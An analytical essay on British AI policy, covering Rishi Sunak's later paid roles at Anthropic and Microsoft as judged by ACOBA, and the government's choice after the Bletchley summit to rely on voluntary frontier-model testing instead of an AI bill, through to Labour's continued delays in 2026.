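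Sunak took other work before his roles at Anthropic and Microsoft. ACOBA's *Sunak, Rishi*, the index of its advice to him, begins with a speakers' agency in December 2024, then lists Stanford, Oxford and the investment bank Goldman Sachs before the AI companies. The declarations collected in TheyWorkForYou's *Rishi Sunak* (2026) include almost £1.1 million from Goldman for six months, also donated. That is nearly as much as Anthropic and Microsoft together paid for a year. He earned about £709,000 more from five speeches, for less than 20 hours' work, and the register does not mark those fees as donated. He clearly could have found well-paid work without organising an AI summit.

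Giving the money away is good evidence that Sunak did not take these two jobs to get richer. But his critics mostly accused him of wanting to belong to the technology world, and it is weaker evidence against that, because he could want to belong without wanting the salary.

The committee came closer to testing the charge. It decided that nobody could reasonably see the Anthropic job as a reward for what Sunak had done in office. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specific to the company, and Sunak said Anthropic had first approached him after he stepped down as leader of the opposition. The committee understood that he had met the company's representatives in a small group only once as prime minister, at the May 2023 round table. (The list of meetings attached to the Microsoft letter dates a meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind to 24 April, perhaps a slip for 24 May.)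 Sunak also told the committee that his background in finance and technology, rather than his time in office, made him a natural fit. That is hard to accept in full, since he was also offering the company his understanding of geopolitics.

The Microsoft job was a closer case. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) lists Sunak's one-to-one meetings with Gates, the company's co-founder, and with OpenAI, in which Microsoft was the largest investor. Sunak had also announced a £2.5 billion Microsoft investment in Britain in November 2023. But his government passed a competition law in 2024 that could cost Microsoft money in cloud computing. The committee concluded that he could not reasonably be thought to have made any specific decision in anticipation of the role, but accepted that some of his policies might have helped the company indirectly.

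These findings make a bargain with either company very unlikely. But the critics of 2023 accused Sunak of trying to please the whole industry, not of striking a bargain, and a politician can please an industry without making a decision about any particular company. The committee was not asked to judge his manner at Lancaster House. His later jobs make it only somewhat more likely that he already liked the idea of such work in 2023.

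The jobs Sunak's associates have taken give critics a more practical reason to worry. His former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, joined Anthropic's external affairs team in May 2025, several months before Sunak joined the company, according to ACOBA's *Liam Booth-Smith* (2025). Clifford followed in September 2026, to run Anthropic's relations with governments outside North America. He had planned to keep chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science with public money, and a government department had approved the arrangement. He gave up the chair five days after joining Anthropic, under pressure from senior MPs who wanted to know how officials had cleared the conflict of interest, according to Stan's *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (2026).

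## The King's Speech without an AI bill

On 7 November 2023, five days after the Bletchley summit closed, King Charles read out the laws that Sunak's government planned for the last session of Parliament before the election. They did not include an AI bill. Sunak's critics could now complain that he had warned the world about AI but brought in no new rules at home, which was a more concrete complaint than his supposed vanity.

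### The duty the government had promised

The government itself had raised the expectation of legislation in its white paper. The paper set out five principles covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge decisions, which regulators would apply voluntarily at first. But the government also expected to require regulators by law to have "due regard" to the principles, "when parliamentary time allows".

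In *The governance of artificial intelligence*, published on 31 August 2023, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called for a narrow AI bill in the King's Speech. The committee, chaired by Greg Clark and made up of MPs from three parties, approved of using existing regulators. But it said that without a bill in that session, the election would delay any new law until late 2025, nearly three years after the white paper. By then, the MPs feared, the EU's AI Act might have become the standard for everyone else. They also asked for a "gap analysis" of whether regulators had the money and legal powers to apply the principles.

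Clark called the lack of a bill "disappointing". He urged ministers to reconsider and to promise a bill in their response to the white paper consultation (Landi, 2023, *Lack of AI Bill disappointing, says technology committee chairman*).

### Five weeks of questions

The next day, 8 November, Clark's committee questioned Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for digital technology. Mian said ministers saw no need for a bill because they had no evidence that regulators lacked powers, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). When Clark asked whether the Electoral Commission could stop deepfakes (realistic fabricated images or recordings) from disrupting an election, Mian did not know. Clark said it would be "the most bizarre remarkable coincidence" if no regulator's powers needed adjusting.

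Mian replied that Parliament was already updating the law through the new Online Safety Act and bills on digital markets and data protection. That was a fair answer for the regulators those laws covered, but Clark pointed out that other regulators had no such bill. The government had decided against legislation before finding out whether its regulators needed any.

On 9 November Donelan reported to the Commons on the summit. Matt Rodda, Labour's spokesman on AI, said the King's Speech included a bill on pedicabs, the rickshaws that carry tourists around London, but not one on frontier AI. He thought Sunak confused the public by describing serious dangers and then saying he was in no rush to regulate. He also asked how the government would compel a new company with advanced AI to join the voluntary testing scheme, and what would happen if a company "does not want to co-operate any more". In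 her reply, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), Donelan called the testing agreement "monumental" but answered neither question.

The pedicab comparison was a little unfair, since licensing rickshaws is much simpler than regulating AI, but it showed that the government had some parliamentary time to spare. The pedicabs bill became law in April 2024, less than six months after the King's Speech.

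Clark raised the issue again on 13 December, when Donelan appeared before his committee. He asked how a single-clause bill requiring regulators to have due regard to the government's own principles could stifle innovation. Donelan said it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on just that aspect of AI. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) from that day, she also argued that the white paper had set no deadline within that Parliament. When Clark reminded her of the phrase about parliamentary time, she agreed it was there.

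### Three demands that critics ran together

Clark's bill would have bound regulators such as Ofcom, which oversees communications, and the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law. Its duty of due regard was fairly weak, because a public body must consider the principles seriously but can decide that other things matter more. Someone who believed a regulator had ignored the principles could have gone to court.

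The duty alone would not have given regulators new powers or money. Clark obscured this when he said, in a statement on the King's Speech published by WiredGov, that the short bill would make sure regulators' powers were "up to date". Updating them would have required further clauses, which nobody could have written without the gap analysis.

Clark's bill would also have done little about frontier models. The Information Commissioner could already act against an AI company that misused personal data, and the duty might have made him pay more attention to fairness when he did. But no regulator had the job of checking whether an unreleased model could help someone build a biological weapon. The AI Safety Institute, which was part of a government department, did that work. If the bill had passed, OpenAI or Google could still have refused to let the institute test a model.

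In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then Labour's science spokesman, told the BBC that a Labour government would replace the voluntary testing agreement with a statutory one requiring developers to share their test data. This would have answered Rodda's questions, at least for companies doing business in Britain. But Labour did not publish a draft bill, so it never had to settle which models the rules would cover or what would happen when a model failed a test.

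Unions and civil society groups complained instead that the summit had marginalised the people most affected by AI. Just before it began, more than 100 organisations and individuals made this complaint in an open letter to Sunak, which also called the summit a missed opportunity. The Trades Union Congress (TUC) coordinated the letter with two digital rights groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories were worried about existing harms, such as workers losing their jobs because of an algorithm or lenders profiling people by postcode. Labour's rules for frontier developers would have done little about these cases, because an employer can sack someone unfairly with quite simple software. Clark's duty might have helped a little, through the fairness principle. In April 2024 the TUC published its own draft bill on AI at work, which would have given workers a right to human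 review of high-risk decisions.

Mian told Clark's committee that reporters had "massively oversold" the conflict between present and future risks. Matt Clifford, the summit's organiser, said the institute's staff had opened one session at Bletchley with a demonstration of bias, in which a model gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed working class. So the organisers had not ignored present harms. The government's domestic record was worse. It had a voluntary standard for public bodies to disclose how they used algorithms. Clark said they had produced only six reports in more than a year, and that the white paper did not mention the standard. This record supports the letter's complaint about neglect better than the summit's guest list does.

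### Why ministers wanted to wait

Donelan argued mainly that legislation was too slow, because a law took about a year to pass and developers would release their next models within six months. She said the government had therefore acted faster by persuading companies to accept testing before release and publish their safety policies, and by setting up an institute to study the models. She accepted that every country would have to legislate eventually, but she did not want to write permanent solutions to problems that nobody properly understood, or to discourage companies from developing AI in Britain. She also said EU officials had told her that their new AI Office would not be fully working for two or three years.

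The six-month deadline justified starting with a voluntary agreement, but it didn't justify putting off work on a bill, because developers were obviously going to keep releasing models after the next batch. Judging by the pedicabs bill, Clark's single clause probably didn't need a year. A longer bill might well have run out of time, since Sunak called the election about six months after the King's Speech.

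Donelan's argument about understanding the risks was stronger, particularly against Labour. In 2023 there was no agreed way to test whether a frontier model was safe. Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative member of Clark's committee, told Donelan he was pleased there was no bill, because the people calling for legislation could not say what should be in it. But Clark could say exactly what he wanted, and the government had already written the principles. Donelan also objected that one clause would leave out the other issues, but a longer bill could have covered them.

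She was roughly right about the EU. The European Commission has had powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, two years and eight months after she spoke.

The government kept to its position when it finally responded to the white paper consultation on 6 February 2024. It would not create the due regard duty for now, and would consider binding rules for the most capable models only if voluntary measures and existing law proved inadequate. It also agreed to review the gaps in regulators' powers and gave regulators £10 million to build their expertise. Clark's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the funding "clearly insufficient" in its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). The MPs calculated that if 14 regulators shared the money equally, each would get about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual turnover in Britain, although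 this comparison gives little indication of what a regulator needs.

The committee published that report on 28 May 2024, six days after Sunak called the election. It noted that there was no longer time to change any regulator's powers, as it had warned the previous August. It had earlier called for an immediate bill, but now asked the next government to be ready to legislate if the voluntary approach failed, and to report to Parliament every three months on whether that approach was working.

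### Whether the summit took the place of a bill

Ministers had put off AI legislation before Sunak announced the Bletchley summit, so it cannot have been their original reason for the delay. The clearest sign that officials were preparing a frontier AI law came only in April 2024, five months after the summit, when the Financial Times reported that they were "beginning to craft" one.

The summit probably did delay some less visible work. In the white paper, the government had promised to give regulators initial guidance on the principles within six months, by the end of September 2023. It published the guidance about four months late, in February 2024, together with the consultation response that ministers had held back until after the summit. Mian said that Sunak and Donelan had both given the summit "a massive amount of time". The delay was modest, but it is the best evidence for the charge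 that the summit was a distraction.

The Bletchley summit also gave ministers an answer when MPs asked about legislation. In November, Donelan told the Commons that the government could have waited a year for its own law, as if it had to choose between a law and the summit. When Clark asked her in December whether to expect a bill, she said no and moved straight on to the summit and the testing agreement.

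The summit gave the government some political cover for not introducing an AI bill, but it also drew attention to the omission and made it harder to defend. Rodda quoted Sunak's warnings about chemical weapons and terrorism from a week before Bletchley, and asked why such dangers did not call for urgent legislation. Clark congratulated the government on the summit, then cited its success as an argument for a bill. Sunak would probably have left an AI bill out of the King's Speech even without the summit.

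### Labour's turn

Labour's record in government makes the summit look even less important as a cause. The party won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In its first King's Speech, on 17 July, it said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but it did not include an AI bill. That November Kyle, by then science secretary, said he would legislate within a year to make the voluntary agreements binding. The Guardian reported in June 2025 that ministers had postponed this in favour of a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

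There was still no AI bill in early December 2026. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government could not agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should address. On 30 November Andy Burnham, now the Labour prime minister, told the Liaison Committee that countries must urgently agree that humans should always keep control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that he wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British bill. Labour had criticised Sunak for much the same order of priorities.

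Clark's committee had worried about having to wait until late 2025, but the wait has been even longer. Its fear of being overtaken was only partly justified. The EU's law has come into force in stages, but in January 2025 President Trump revoked the American executive order that Clark had held up as an example.

Ministers have tried to get some powers through another bill. On 19 October 2026 they tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which aims to protect essential services from cyberattacks. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and penalise those that refused. The developer of a model used by an energy company or data centre could count as a critical supplier. Smith objected that ministers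 had added such broad powers late, leaving Parliament little chance to examine them.

Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower purpose of finding out how cyber incidents involving AI happen and preventing them from recurring. Even if Parliament approves the amendment, it would take time to have much effect, because consultation and secondary legislation (the detailed rules that ministers make under an act) would follow.

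### If a company stops cooperating

The day before Rodda asked about companies leaving the testing scheme, Clifford told Clark's committee that the agreement was not binding and that companies could, in theory, "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". He thought they had entered into it in good faith, and all nine developers he had invited had signed up. But within months there were reports that the institute was struggling to get access to unreleased models. Clark's committee said in its final report that this would be "a major concern" if true.

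Clifford could not make new companies join either, though he hoped that any that came close to the frontier would. He did not expect to test Chinese models, partly because Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad. They have since started to. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, that cheap Chinese models could become widely embedded in the British economy. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so their developers cannot easily control them after release.

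The same MPs confirmed that Britain still had no legal framework for frontier AI. The institute now gets early access to some of the most advanced models, but this depends on companies' goodwill. The committee listed ten gaps in the law, including the lack of power to demand access to a model, require incident reports or stop a release. Because cooperation is voluntary, a company may not act on the institute's concerns if it disagrees that a model is dangerous.

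A law would have limited power because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. Britain could fine them or restrict their business in the country, but they could respond by withholding their best models. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain has no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain its figure, but the EU's higher figure suggests that stricter rules may lead companies to delay or withhold more models. Some delay may be worth accepting if the institute uses the time to test a model before its public release.
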